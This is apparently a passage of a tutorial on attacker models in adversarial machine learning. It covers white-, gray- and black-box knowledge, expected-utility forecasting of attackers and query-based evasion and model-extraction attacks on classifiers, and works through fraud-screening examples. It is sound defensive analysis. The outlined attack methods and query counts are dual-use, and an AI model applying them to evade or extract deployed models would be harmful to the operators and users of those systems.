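# Gray-Box Attacker Models: Planning for an Adversary Who Maximizes Expected Utility

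## What an attacker model specifies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Many of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, payments into fraudulent and honest ones, or photographs by what they show. A spammer gains when the filter misclassifies his message, so he has a reason to keep changing it until it gets through. Ordinary statistical practice doesn't account for this behavior. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attribute the problem to the assumption that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as the data it learned from, which fails once somebody alters the data for his own benefit.

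An attacker model, or threat model, is the defender's description of the attacker she is preparing for. Biggio and Roli (2017) show why she needs one in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field that starts with work on spam filters in 2004. Spammers first got past text filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images, so spammers added random noise to the images. A defender who only reacts cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen yet. Biggio and Roli recommend that she simulate attacks before deploying the system, which requires her to specify the attacker.

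### Aims, knowledge and abilities

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and capability to manipulate data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the same three parts and by the stage of learning at which they occur.

An attacker model first specifies the attacker's aim. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets the answer he wants on particular inputs. For example, he gets a malicious file classified as harmless. An availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information about the model or its training data. For generative models, the NIST taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's protections against harmful uses.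 Biggio and Roli also distinguish attackers by whether they target a particular victim or any victim, and whether they need a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

These aims all concern the system and leave out what the attacker gains from it. Rios Insua and colleagues mention gains such as money, fatalities and damage to a reputation. A fraudster wants a misclassification only because it gets him the payment, so a very small payment is hardly worth the effort of evading the screen.

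Attackers' abilities differ mainly in when they can interfere. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a working model. In a *poisoning* attack, he alters the data from which the model learns; Vassilev and colleagues also count tampering with the model's own parameters as poisoning. Rios Insua and colleagues give two small demonstrations of evasion. They built a neural network that read 99% of handwritten digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to 62% after slight changes to the images that left a 2 still looking like a 2 to a person. They then let an adversary alter spam emails by adding a word common in legitimate mail. The share of spam that their filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, with wide variation over 100 repetitions.

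The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker abilities: control over training data, the model, inputs at the time of use, and source code; the ability to send queries and see the responses; and a "label limit", though this is really a restriction on attackers who poison training data. Some attacks need two of these abilities. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents an input containing the same pattern. The application also limits what the attacker can do. For example, malware must still work after its author disguises it.

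Biggio and Roli then turn the three parts into an optimization problem. The attacker looks for the alteration, among those his abilities allow, that best serves his aim as far as his knowledge lets him judge. This adds a fourth assumption, that the attacker optimizes, which does not follow from his aims, knowledge and abilities.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge of a classifier into four components: the training data, the features (the measurements of each input that the classifier uses, such as word counts), the learning algorithm, and the parameters (the numbers learned in training). Their classes of attacker differ in which of these the attacker has and which he must find a substitute for.

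| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge (gray-box), surrogate data | stand-in | known | known | estimated |
| Limited knowledge (gray-box), surrogate learner | stand-in | known | stand-in | estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | stand-in | stand-in | stand-in | estimated |

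The gray-box attacker in the table collects data like the defender's, perhaps labels them using the real classifier, and trains a substitute. He works out his attack on the substitute and then tries it on the real classifier.

Biggio and Roli point out that the term "zero knowledge" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, so he has a fair idea of what its designers trained it on. He also needs to know roughly which features it uses, because adding code that never executes won't affect a detector that watches programs as they run.

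The term is now used more loosely. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries, and gray-box covers everything in between. Their gray-box examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The second would look nearly white-box to most readers, and does not fit Biggio and Roli's typical gray-box case, in which the attacker lacks the parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers language models that act through software tools, limits the term to attackers who know the architecture but not the weights (the parameters of a neural network).

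The label "gray-box" conveys little without a list of what the attacker knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found the attacker's knowledge so loosely specified that the threat models were hard to compare. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training process and any defence. In their comparison, attackers with no access to the model did almost as well as better-informed ones when they had enough information about the training data or the training process, which suggests that the classes of attacker can't be ranked in a simple order.

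Researchers disagree about which class is the most realistic. Rios Insua and colleagues hold that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, and that gray-box attacks are the most common type in security. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. The disagreement is probably partly about terminology, since a "black-box" attacker may know a lot about the task and the data. Counts of research papers do not settle it, because they show what researchers study and are only indirect evidence of what attackers know. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found 77 papers on threats to AI agents that state the attacker's access. Of these, 51.9% assume query access only, 27.3% no access to the model, 15.6% a white-box attacker, and 5.2% (four papers) a gray-box one. The survey attributes this pattern partly to convenience, since black-box attacks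 are the easiest to study.

### Expected utility

The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o given a) is the agent's probability for outcome o given act a, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values o.

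A defender who knows only how an attacker ranks outcomes cannot yet predict what he will do. She also needs some idea of how strongly he prefers one outcome to another. In the worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take the umbrella. If carrying the umbrella were instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and a dry walk with free hands 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella at home would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so she should leave it.

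Utility need not be money, and the theory does not require selfish preferences. For example, a saboteur who risks prison for a cause can maximize expected utility, just as a thief can.

Expected utility theory is better established as advice on how to choose than as a prediction of how people do choose, and a defender who forecasts attacks with it is using it for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning how to pursue one's ends, whatever they are. The same entry notes that typical people do not conform to it.

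### What the attacker knows and how he chooses

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the system. His goals and the rule by which he picks an attack are separate matters, although a phrase like "a gray-box attacker" can seem to cover them too. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, separates knowledge from choice in listing the ingredients of a security game. The players may have full, partial or noisy information, and in each case they may choose the best response to their beliefs, follow rules of thumb, settle for the first option that is good enough, or guard against their own worst loss.

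Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, draw a similar distinction from the forecaster's side. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a Bayesian method in which the defender forecasts an opponent's action by modeling his decision problem, including her uncertainty about his aims and beliefs. In their example, Daphne bids against Apollo for a rare book in a sealed-bid auction. She does not know what the book is worth to him, how much money he has, or how he chooses his bid. He may compute a game-theoretic equilibrium, or he may just offer some fraction of the most he would pay. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how he chooses *concept uncertainty*, and it would remain even if Daphne learned exactly what the book is worth to him.

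A gray-box attacker therefore need not maximize expected utility. Suppose a fraudster knows what kind of classifier a bank uses but not its parameters. He may repeat the attack that worked last month and stop as soon as one payment goes through. Or he may favor better attacks without reliably choosing the best. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) describes an attacker this way, using a quantal-response model in which actions with higher expected utility are more probable but no action is certain.

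Conversely, a black-box attacker may be a perfect maximizer. Banks and colleagues analyse a game in which attacker and defender move at the same time, so the attacker cannot see which defence the defender has chosen. He assigns a probability to each possible defence and picks the attack with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. His ignorance may make the probabilities inaccurate, but he can still maximize expected utility with them.

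Gray-box knowledge pairs naturally with expected utility. An attacker who knows a classifier completely can usually compute its output for any input, so he only has to rank the results unless something other than the classifier is uncertain. An attacker with partial knowledge must choose under uncertainty, and expected utility is the standard rule for that. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives one way to model this uncertainty. Its gray-box attacker has a list of models that the defender might be using and a degree of belief in each. He predicts the response to an altered input by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by those beliefs.

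An attacker model must also specify how the attacker chooses an input given his beliefs about the system. In one attack, he tries to bring the *average* prediction close to a target. Suppose he wants the system to output 3 and considers two models equally likely, and that for some input one model would output 0 and the other 6. The average is exactly 3, so this attacker would consider the input ideal, although neither model would give him the output he wants. An expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs, who loses more the further the output lands from 3, would consider it a poor choice.

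Expected-utility maximization is also something the defender believes about the attacker. In *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the defender "may believe that like her" the attacker maximizes expected utility, but she typically doesn't know his utilities and probabilities, so she describes her uncertainty about them with her own distributions. A model that predicts attacks from what the attacker wants, believes and can do is an *incentive-based model*, and it can be wrong about his incentives even when it is right about his knowledge.

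Game-theoretic models often also assume *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows it. Once one of them says so aloud, they all know that they all know. The first game-theoretic model of spam filtering, from 2004, assumed that the defender and the spammer knew all of each other's parameters. Rios Insua and colleagues find this unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Common knowledge differs from perfect knowledge, which concerns only what the attacker knows about the system. An attacker can have perfect knowledge without common knowledge, as when an insider has a copy of every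 parameter but the defender doesn't know what the insider wants.

Some authors also call an attacker model "black box" when it makes no assumption about how the attacker decides. The term then refers to the attacker's decision-making rather than the defender's system, so the attacker in such a model can still have full knowledge of the defence. If the attacker in the model does whatever harms the defender most within a fixed set of allowed attacks, *worst-case model* is a clearer name. That name is also ambiguous, because Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box analysis as a test against "worst-case adversaries", by which they mean the best informed. The best-informed attacker doesn't necessarily try to do the most harm. A burglar with the full plans of a bank still wants the money and has no reason to burn the building down.

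Banks and colleagues complain that game theory generally assumes the most damaging opponent and so recommends expensive protection. This complaint fits zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, better than game theory as a whole. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who maximizes expected utility and judges the odds as the defender does will choose the attack that is worst for the defender, so the incentive-based and worst-case models agree. They differ once the attacker wants something other than the defender's loss. A model that neither describes the attacker's choice nor assumes maximal harm still needs some other basis for predicting attacks, even if it is only the frequencies of last year's attacks, and its author should state that basis.

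## Deciding what the attacker knows

A defender who plans for a gray-box attacker has to decide which parts of her system he knows. In the first step of their procedure, Rios Insua and colleagues ask for a security assessment of which elements an attacker can access and a judgment of how well he knows each one. The defender can go through the training data, features, architecture, parameters, thresholds and outputs, and ask whether an attacker can see each one, guess it, or learn it by sending inputs and watching the responses. The table does this for an imaginary bank that screens card payments for fraud.

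| Part of the screen | What a fraudster can see or guess beforehand | What he can learn by trying payments |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Something similar, if he can buy stolen payment records | Very little |
| Features | The obvious ones, such as amount, time and country | Some others, by changing one detail at a time |
| Architecture | A short list of common types | Little, and he seldom needs it |
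| Parameters | Nothing | An approximation, by training a substitute |
| Threshold for blocking | Perhaps a round sum | A good estimate, by raising the amount until a payment fails |
| Outputs | That the bank approves or declines | The decision on each of his payments, but no score |

A fraudster can exploit the threshold without knowing anything about the model. Rios Insua and colleagues describe one who finds that a huge transaction is more likely to be detected and switches to several smaller ones.

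The rows also depend on each other. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who has the training data and knows the learning algorithm can run the algorithm himself. If the algorithm is deterministic, he gets the defender's exact classifier without sending any queries. A bank therefore hides very little by guarding its parameters if it uses a standard algorithm and trains on data that anyone can buy.

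Fenaux and Kerschbaum use such dependencies to rank pieces of information. One piece ranks above another if an attacker who has it can feasibly compute the other. A model's parameters rank above its scores (the numbers it computes for each possible label), because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores for any input. The scores rank above the predicted label, which is the label with the highest score. Knowing the exact architecture ranks above having a list of possible ones, and knowing a defence with its settings ranks above knowing only which defence it is. Many pairs have no ranking, such as scores and training data, because an attacker cannot feasibly compute the training data from the scores, or the scores from the training data alone.

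A defender can't measure an attacker's strength by counting the things he knows. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison, training information nearly made up for having no access to the model, but it added little for attackers who already had the parameters. One substitute attack without the training data made a classifier of small photographs err 47% of the time, while another attack that had the data reached 93% on classifiers for the same set of photographs. The attacks and the targets also differed, so the data account for an unknown part of the gap. None of the 83 papers Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any information about the defence, which is odd because companies often announce their defences.

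### White-box, black-box and gray-box games

Rios Insua and colleagues represent the classes of attacker with three games. In each game, the defender chooses a defence d and the attacker chooses an attack a.

In the white-box game the defender moves first, and the attacker sees d before he chooses. He may still be unsure of the outcome θ, for instance because a bank employee might happen to look at the payment. He therefore computes the expected utility of each attack,

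ψ_A(d, a) = ∫ u_A(a, θ) p_A(θ | d, a) dθ,

where u_A is his utility and p_A his probability, and picks the attack with the highest value. With only a few possible outcomes, the integral becomes the sum given earlier.

The black-box game is the simultaneous game described earlier. The attacker doesn't see d, so he averages ψ_A(d, a) over the possible defences, weighted by his probabilities π_A(d), and picks the attack with the highest average.

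In the gray-box game, the defender again moves first, and the attacker sees her choice d but not her private information v. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows the data behind a classifier but has no access to the algorithm. Strictly, v is something the defender knows before she chooses d, such as the quality of her fraud records. The same calculation works if v is a hidden part of the defence, such as a threshold, and d is only the visible part.

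Both players maximize expected utility in all three games. What separates the games is only the information the attacker has when he chooses.

The simultaneous game may be a poor match for the black-box attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues allow their black-box attacker to query the system, but an attacker who queries a finished classifier and adjusts to its answers is reacting to the defender's choice. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, therefore treat query attacks as sequential. They reserve the simultaneous game for attackers who prepare everything on a substitute and use the real system only to deliver the attack. This seems the better classification. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) makes the related complaint that many papers don't state who moves first. A defender should choose the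 game based on whether the attacker can react to her defence, regardless of whether he is called black-box.

### The gray-box calculation

Suppose first that the defender knows the attacker's utilities and probabilities. She can then predict his response to a defence d in three steps:

1. ψ_A(d, a, v) = ∫ u_A(a, θ, v) p_A(θ | d, a, v) dθ
2. ψ_A(d, a) = ∫ ψ_A(d, a, v) p_A(v | d) dv
3. a*(d) = the attack a with the highest ψ_A(d, a)

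In step 1 the attacker averages over outcomes, as in the white-box game, but separately for each possible value v of the private information. In step 2 he averages these results using his beliefs about v after seeing d. In step 3 he maximizes. The order matters because he has to pick one attack for all the values of v he considers possible. An attacker who knew v could skip step 2 and pick a different attack for each value.

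An invented example illustrates the steps. A bank has either good or poor records of past fraud, and a fraudster doesn't know which. He can see that the bank has installed a new screening system. He is choosing between a large payment worth 1,000 to him and a small one worth 300. A blocked payment costs him 100 because he loses the stolen card. If the bank has good records, a large payment gets through with probability 0.1 and a small one with probability 0.6. If it has poor records, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9.

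In step 1, a large payment against good records has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Attack | Good records | Poor records | Average over his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | 10 | 670 | 142 |
| Small payment | 140 | 260 | 164 |

Step 2 uses the attacker's beliefs. Before looking at the bank's defence, he thought good and poor records equally likely. But he thinks 80% of banks with good records install this system and only 20% of banks with poor records do, so seeing it raises his probability for good records to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Weighting the two columns by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the averages in the table, and in step 3 he chooses the small payment. If he had ignored what the system suggests about the records and stayed at 0.5, the averages would have been 340 and 200, and he would have chosen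 the large payment. The visible part of a defence can therefore change the attack by changing what the attacker believes about the hidden part.

The term p_A(v | d) is the hardest for the defender to estimate. It depends on how the attacker thinks she chooses her defenses, so she has to model his reasoning about her, and perhaps his beliefs about her reasoning about him. In Rios Insua and colleagues' approach, she continues this process for as long as she has information to support it, then uses a distribution that favors no particular answer. Her forecast must also account for her uncertainty about his utilities.

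The defender can use the same table to work out whether a secret matters. A fraudster who could find out the state of the records before choosing would send a small payment to a bank with good records and a large one to a bank with poor records. His expected utility would be 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 670 = 246. Without this knowledge he gets 164, so the knowledge is worth 82 to him. If small payments were the better choice against both kinds of bank, it would be worth nothing, and the defender could leave the records out of her model of him.

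### Learning by querying

An attacker's beliefs about v can change after he first sees the defence. Suppose the fraudster tests the bank with one large payment, and it gets through. That happens seven times as often at banks with poor records, so his probability for good records falls from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36. A large payment now has an expected utility of 430, against 216 for a small one, so he switches to large payments, although he still doesn't know what records the bank has.

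*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the model before the real attempt, how much information each answer contains, and what data he starts with. Some attackers get no queries. For example, a malware writer may have no way to try his program on the victim's detector. At the other extreme, an attacker may have the model on his own hardware, encrypted so that he cannot read the parameters, and query it as often as he likes.

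In a *score-based* attack, the model returns a score for every label. The attacker makes a small change to an image, keeps it if the score of the correct label drops, and repeats this until another label scores highest. He can also use the differences between scores to estimate the direction in which the model is most sensitive. A *label-only* attack is slower because most small changes don't affect the label, so he learns nothing from them. He usually starts from an image that the model already labels as he wants and moves it step by step toward the image he wants to disguise, checking that the label stays wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the number of queries at dozens for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones. A defender can thus make an attack require more queries by returning only the label.

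However, better information does not always make an attack stronger. Suya and colleagues built an attack for the case in which a model returns the scores of only its few most likely labels. It was the best available for that case but did worse than the best label-only attacks, which use less information, because researchers had put more effort into label-only attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ordering ranks what an attacker could use in principle, so a forecast also has to consider the methods available to him.

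A gray-box attacker may use his queries to train a copy of the model, which is called a *substitute-model* attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) sorts published attacks of this type by the number of queries, from fewer than 10,000 to more than a million. The attacker can reduce the number by preparing first. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), for example, he trains his copy on artificial images and then queries the real model for the labels of a selected few, once each. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers attacks in which the attacker treats the model's responses as equations and solves them for its parameters.

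Building a substitute takes more queries at the start than attacking a single image, but the attacker can then prepare any number of attacks without contacting the defender. Many attackers combine the methods, taking a promising first attempt from a substitute and improving it with a few queries to the real model. This makes it hard to distinguish gray-box attackers from black-box attackers.

### How many queries make up for missing knowledge

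Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. Their attacker has unlimited computing power. He knows the population the data come from, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, and lacks only the particular training sample, so by the usual definitions he is a gray-box attacker. Głuch and Urbanke ask for the smallest number of yes-or-no queries that lets him, with a probability of at least 0.99, cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the classifier completely.

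They prove a lower bound, and the idea behind it is a matter of counting. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have received at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so he chooses among at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. Suppose no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. His plans together then cover at most a share 2^q × s of them. To succeed with probability 0.99 he needs 2^q × s ≥ 0.99, which means

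q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s).

If the best single plan works against only one in a million possible classifiers, the bound is 20 queries. That is not much protection, considering how little the attacker knew about the classifier at the start.

Some systems are harder to attack with few queries. Głuch and Urbanke analyse a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example, on an artificial task with two parallel lines of points. The number of queries an attacker needs to reach a fixed share of white-box success grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because the attacker learns about only one small neighborhood from each answer. They conclude that a defender may be able to hold off an attacker limited to few queries even when she could not stop one with unlimited resources. But their proofs concern artificial tasks and establish only a minimum number of queries,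 not how many would be enough against a deployed model.

Measurements on ordinary image classifiers are less reassuring. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still described the query counts of the best known attacks as high. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports tests of three score-based attacks on a classifier that was about 95% accurate. The attacks could change each color value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Two of them fooled the classifier on every image it had classified correctly, and the third on 99.8% of those images. They needed between 107 and 233 queries per image on average, and the fastest needed 50 or fewer on half of the images. A white-box attacker could not improve on a 100% success rate, so about a hundred queries per image were enough to make up for the attacker's missing knowledge of this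 model.

An attacker who has learned from other models beforehand needs even fewer queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports success on 97.8% of images against one common classifier with 2.19 queries per image. When the same method had to produce one particular wrong label on a classifier of a different design, it succeeded on 64% of images and needed about 60 queries.

These results are for models without defences, and for images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of color values by tiny amounts and a query may cost a fraction of a cent. The fraudster in the earlier example can vary only a few details of a payment. He sees only the decision, and he may lose a card with each failure, so a hundred queries might be too many for him. The defender should therefore estimate the money, time and risk of discovery that each query involves for this attacker, and how many queries he would find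 worth sending. Limiting the query rate helps less than it seems to, because no practical limit stops an attack that needs two queries, and an attacker can spread a larger number over many accounts. Fenaux and colleagues, however, hold that rate limits can deal with most black-box attacks.

### What secrecy is worth

Fenaux and colleagues also measured the value of knowing whether the defender's image classifier has a defence against altered inputs. They ran nine substitute-model attacks against 181 models and found that attackers generally did better when the substitute matched the target, for example when both had a defence. They then compared two zero-sum games, one in which the defender announces her choice and one in which she keeps it secret.

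With one of these attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a defender who announces her choice of model does best with a defended one. The attacker uses a defended substitute, and the defender's model errs on 36.41% of images. If she keeps her choice secret, her best strategy is to choose at random, using an undefended model 21.5% of the time and a defended one otherwise. The attacker then can't be sure which she is using, and the expected error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Secrecy reduced the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy reduced it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the other collection.

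Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security. The effect is in the direction they claim, but it is tiny, because an attacker who reasons well will assume that a sensible defender probably has a defence, and will usually be right. If the attacker had wrongly chosen an undefended substitute, the defended ImageNet models would have misclassified only 30% of images. In gray-box planning generally, secrecy protects the defender mainly when the attacker can't guess what is hidden or doesn't try to.

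*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) varies the attacker's knowledge more widely, in a game where both sides pay for their computing. It extends the game in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), where each side had two options and the most influential factor appeared to be the maximum amount of hostile input. The later game allows any number of options and a white-box, gray-box or black-box attacker. To get realistic numbers for it, Merkle and colleagues ran four attacks in several variants, both directly and through substitute models, on three architectures and two training procedures. This produced 300 data points, each with accuracy, robustness and both sides' computing costs. They then solved the game under a wide range of assumptions.

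Merkle and colleagues found that attacks requiring little effort can be worthwhile, including some that other researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. Two examples are a single alteration that works on many inputs and an attack that stops after a few steps of optimization. An attacker who weighs effort against gain need not use the strongest attack that his knowledge allows, so a defender can't predict his attack just from what he knows. Merkle and colleagues also conclude that, given recent attacks and countermeasures, a rational defender would hide as much of her infrastructure as she can. This suggests a much larger benefit from secrecy than the fraction of a point that Fenaux and colleagues measured, but the two results are compatible, because an attacker can easily guess one yes-or-no fact and will probably find it much harder to guess the architecture, the training procedure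 and the defence together.

### Outdated secrets and needless concessions

A defender should not assume that what she hides will stay hidden. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews a decade of attacks on models that outsiders could only query, and concludes that query access alone is enough to approximate or partly reconstruct a model. A rate limit slows this down but does not cap what an attacker learns over a year. Information can also get out when employees leave or vendors publish documentation. The defender should therefore date the entries in a table like the bank's, and revise p_A(v | d) after a run of suspicious queries or a leak. In the example, a single successful test payment changed her forecast from small payments to large ones. Retraining the model or moving a threshold can make part of the attacker's knowledge obsolete, though his old substitute model may still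 work fairly well.

The opposite error is to assume by habit that the attacker has perfect knowledge, because it feels prudent. The assumption is sometimes justified, and Rios Insua and colleagues consider it useful where a defender fixes her system first and the attacker then has time to study it. But it can also make the forecast worse. If a bank with poor records assumes a white-box fraudster, it will prepare for large payments, since those are the best attack on such a bank. But a gray-box fraudster, who believes the bank's records are probably good, will send small ones.

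It can also lead her to give up accuracy for protection she doesn't need. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, models with defences correctly classified 87.7% of unaltered images in the smaller collection and 71.7% in ImageNet, while models without defences correctly classified 94.0% and 75.8%. The averages come from different sets of models, so the defences may not explain all of the difference, but Samsinger and colleagues also note that every countermeasure proposed up to 2021 reduced accuracy on harmless inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that a defender may not need to accept this loss where other design choices would remove the risk. For instance, the bank might be better protected by holding large payments to new recipients for a day than by using a robust classifier, and the delay would work about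 as well against a fraudster who knew every parameter.

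## Writing down what the attacker wants

An incentive-based model needs a number for how much the attacker values each outcome. If he wants money, the defender can start from his gain if the attack succeeds, what he spends preparing it, and what he loses if the defence stops him. She also has to account for his attitude to risk and include not attacking among his options.

A simple fraud example contains all of these. A thief with a stolen card can try a $2,000 purchase, a $200 purchase or nothing. If the bank blocks him, he loses $300, the combined value of the card and the account he was using. A strict rule blocks the large purchase with probability 0.95 and the small one with probability 0.10. A lax rule blocks them with probabilities 0.40 and 0.05. Suppose for now that the thief knows which rule the bank uses, has no preparation costs, and cares only about his average profit. Under the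 strict rule, the large purchase is worth 0.05 × 2,000 − 0.95 × 300 = −$185 to him.

| Purchase | Strict rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$185 | $1,080 |
| $200 | $150 | $175 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

The thief makes the small purchase under the strict rule and the large one under the lax rule, so which attack the bank faces depends on its rule. A bank that has only ever used the lax rule will have records full of large frauds. If it tests the strict rule on those records, the rule will block 95% of them. But once the bank adopts the strict rule, thieves will switch to small purchases, and the rule will block only 10% of those.

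In general, an attack with gain G, preparation cost C, probability p of being blocked and loss L if blocked has the expected value

(1 − p) × G − p × L − C.

### Costs and losses

A preparation cost that is the same for every attack can't change which attack is best, but it can make the thief give up. If he had to spend more than $150 before either purchase, he would give up under the strict rule but still make $2,000 purchases under the lax rule. A cost that applies to only one attack can change which one he chooses. If large purchases required an established account that cost him more than $905, he would make small purchases under the lax rule too.

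The defender should count only costs that the attacker has yet to pay. Once he has bought the account, its price no longer gives him a reason to hold back. She should also avoid counting any cost twice. If she includes the account in what he loses when blocked, she should add to C only what he spends whether or not the attack succeeds.

The attacker's gain depends on when the defender catches him. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who keeps his reward even when the defender detects him, but then pays a detection cost. Their example is malware in an app store, which earns its owner money until the store removes it. If the bank flagged purchases only after the goods had shipped, the large purchase under the strict rule would be worth 2,000 − 0.95 × 300 = $1,715 instead of −$185. The thief would go back to large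 purchases even though the rule was as accurate as before.

Dritsoula and colleagues interpret the detection cost as the future attacks the attacker can no longer carry out. This can make L much larger than the price of a card. For example, if the thief's account would have earned him another $1,500, he loses $1,800 when the bank closes it. They also find that in their game the defender should base her decision on how much an attack would earn the attacker. She flags anything that would earn him more than a threshold, which she picks at random so that he can't stay just below it. A standard classifier such as logistic regression doesn't use his reward to separate attacks from normal use.

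### Deterrence

If every attack has negative expected utility for the thief, he does nothing. Deterrence therefore follows from the model, and the defender doesn't have to assume it. With no preparation cost, an attack has negative expected utility once the loss exceeds (1 − p) × G / p.

| Purchase | Loss above which it stops paying, strict rule | Loss above which it stops paying, lax rule |
|---|---|---|
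| $2,000 | $105 | $3,000 |
| $200 | $1,800 | $3,800 |

If the thief knows the rule is strict, small fraud stops being profitable once being blocked costs him more than $1,800. Under the lax rule, he prefers large purchases until that loss reaches about $2,886, then small ones until it reaches $3,800, above which he does nothing. A model without the option of doing nothing would still predict small purchases, however large the loss.

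The bank has little control over the loss, which depends on the price of stolen cards and on the police, but it has more control over the probability of a block. If it blocked 20% of small purchases instead of 10%, a loss of $800 would be enough to deter small fraud. This would also inconvenience some honest customers, because a rule that catches more small frauds usually blocks more legitimate purchases.

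Doing nothing is worth zero only if the thief has no other use for the card. Suppose he could make $160 with it at another bank. He would then go there instead of attacking a bank with the strict rule, where his best attack is worth $150. For the bank with the strict rule, this is as good as deterrence, but a regulator who wants less fraud overall would see no benefit.

### Attitude to risk

The calculations so far treat $2,000 as ten times as good as $200. A thief who likes to gamble might value it at more than ten times as much, and a cautious one at less. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) uses the utility function exp(ρ(Y − B)), where Y is what the attacker gains or loses, B is the cost of carrying out the attack, and ρ is a positive number that measures his taste for risk. The function gets steeper as Y − B grows, so the attacker gives a lot of weight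 to a small chance of a large gain.

The next table applies the function to the thief with ρ = 2 per thousand dollars. For the cautious thief, it uses the mirror image, −exp(−2x), where x is his gain or loss in thousands of dollars. Each entry is the certain payment the thief would consider exactly as good as attempting the purchase.

| Thief | Large, strict rule | Small, strict rule | Large, lax rule | Small, lax rule |
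|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −$275 | $121 | $151 | $159 |
| Neutral | −$185 | $150 | $1,080 | $175 |
| Gambler | $590 | $167 | $1,748 | $184 |

Under both rules, the gambler attempts large purchases and the cautious thief attempts small ones. Only the neutral thief changes his attack with the rule. Naveiro and colleagues assume that attackers like risk but offer no evidence for it. In this example, that assumption alone would reverse the forecast for a bank with the strict rule. A defender who doesn't know her attackers' attitude to risk should work out the forecast for several possible attitudes.

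### From spam to card payments

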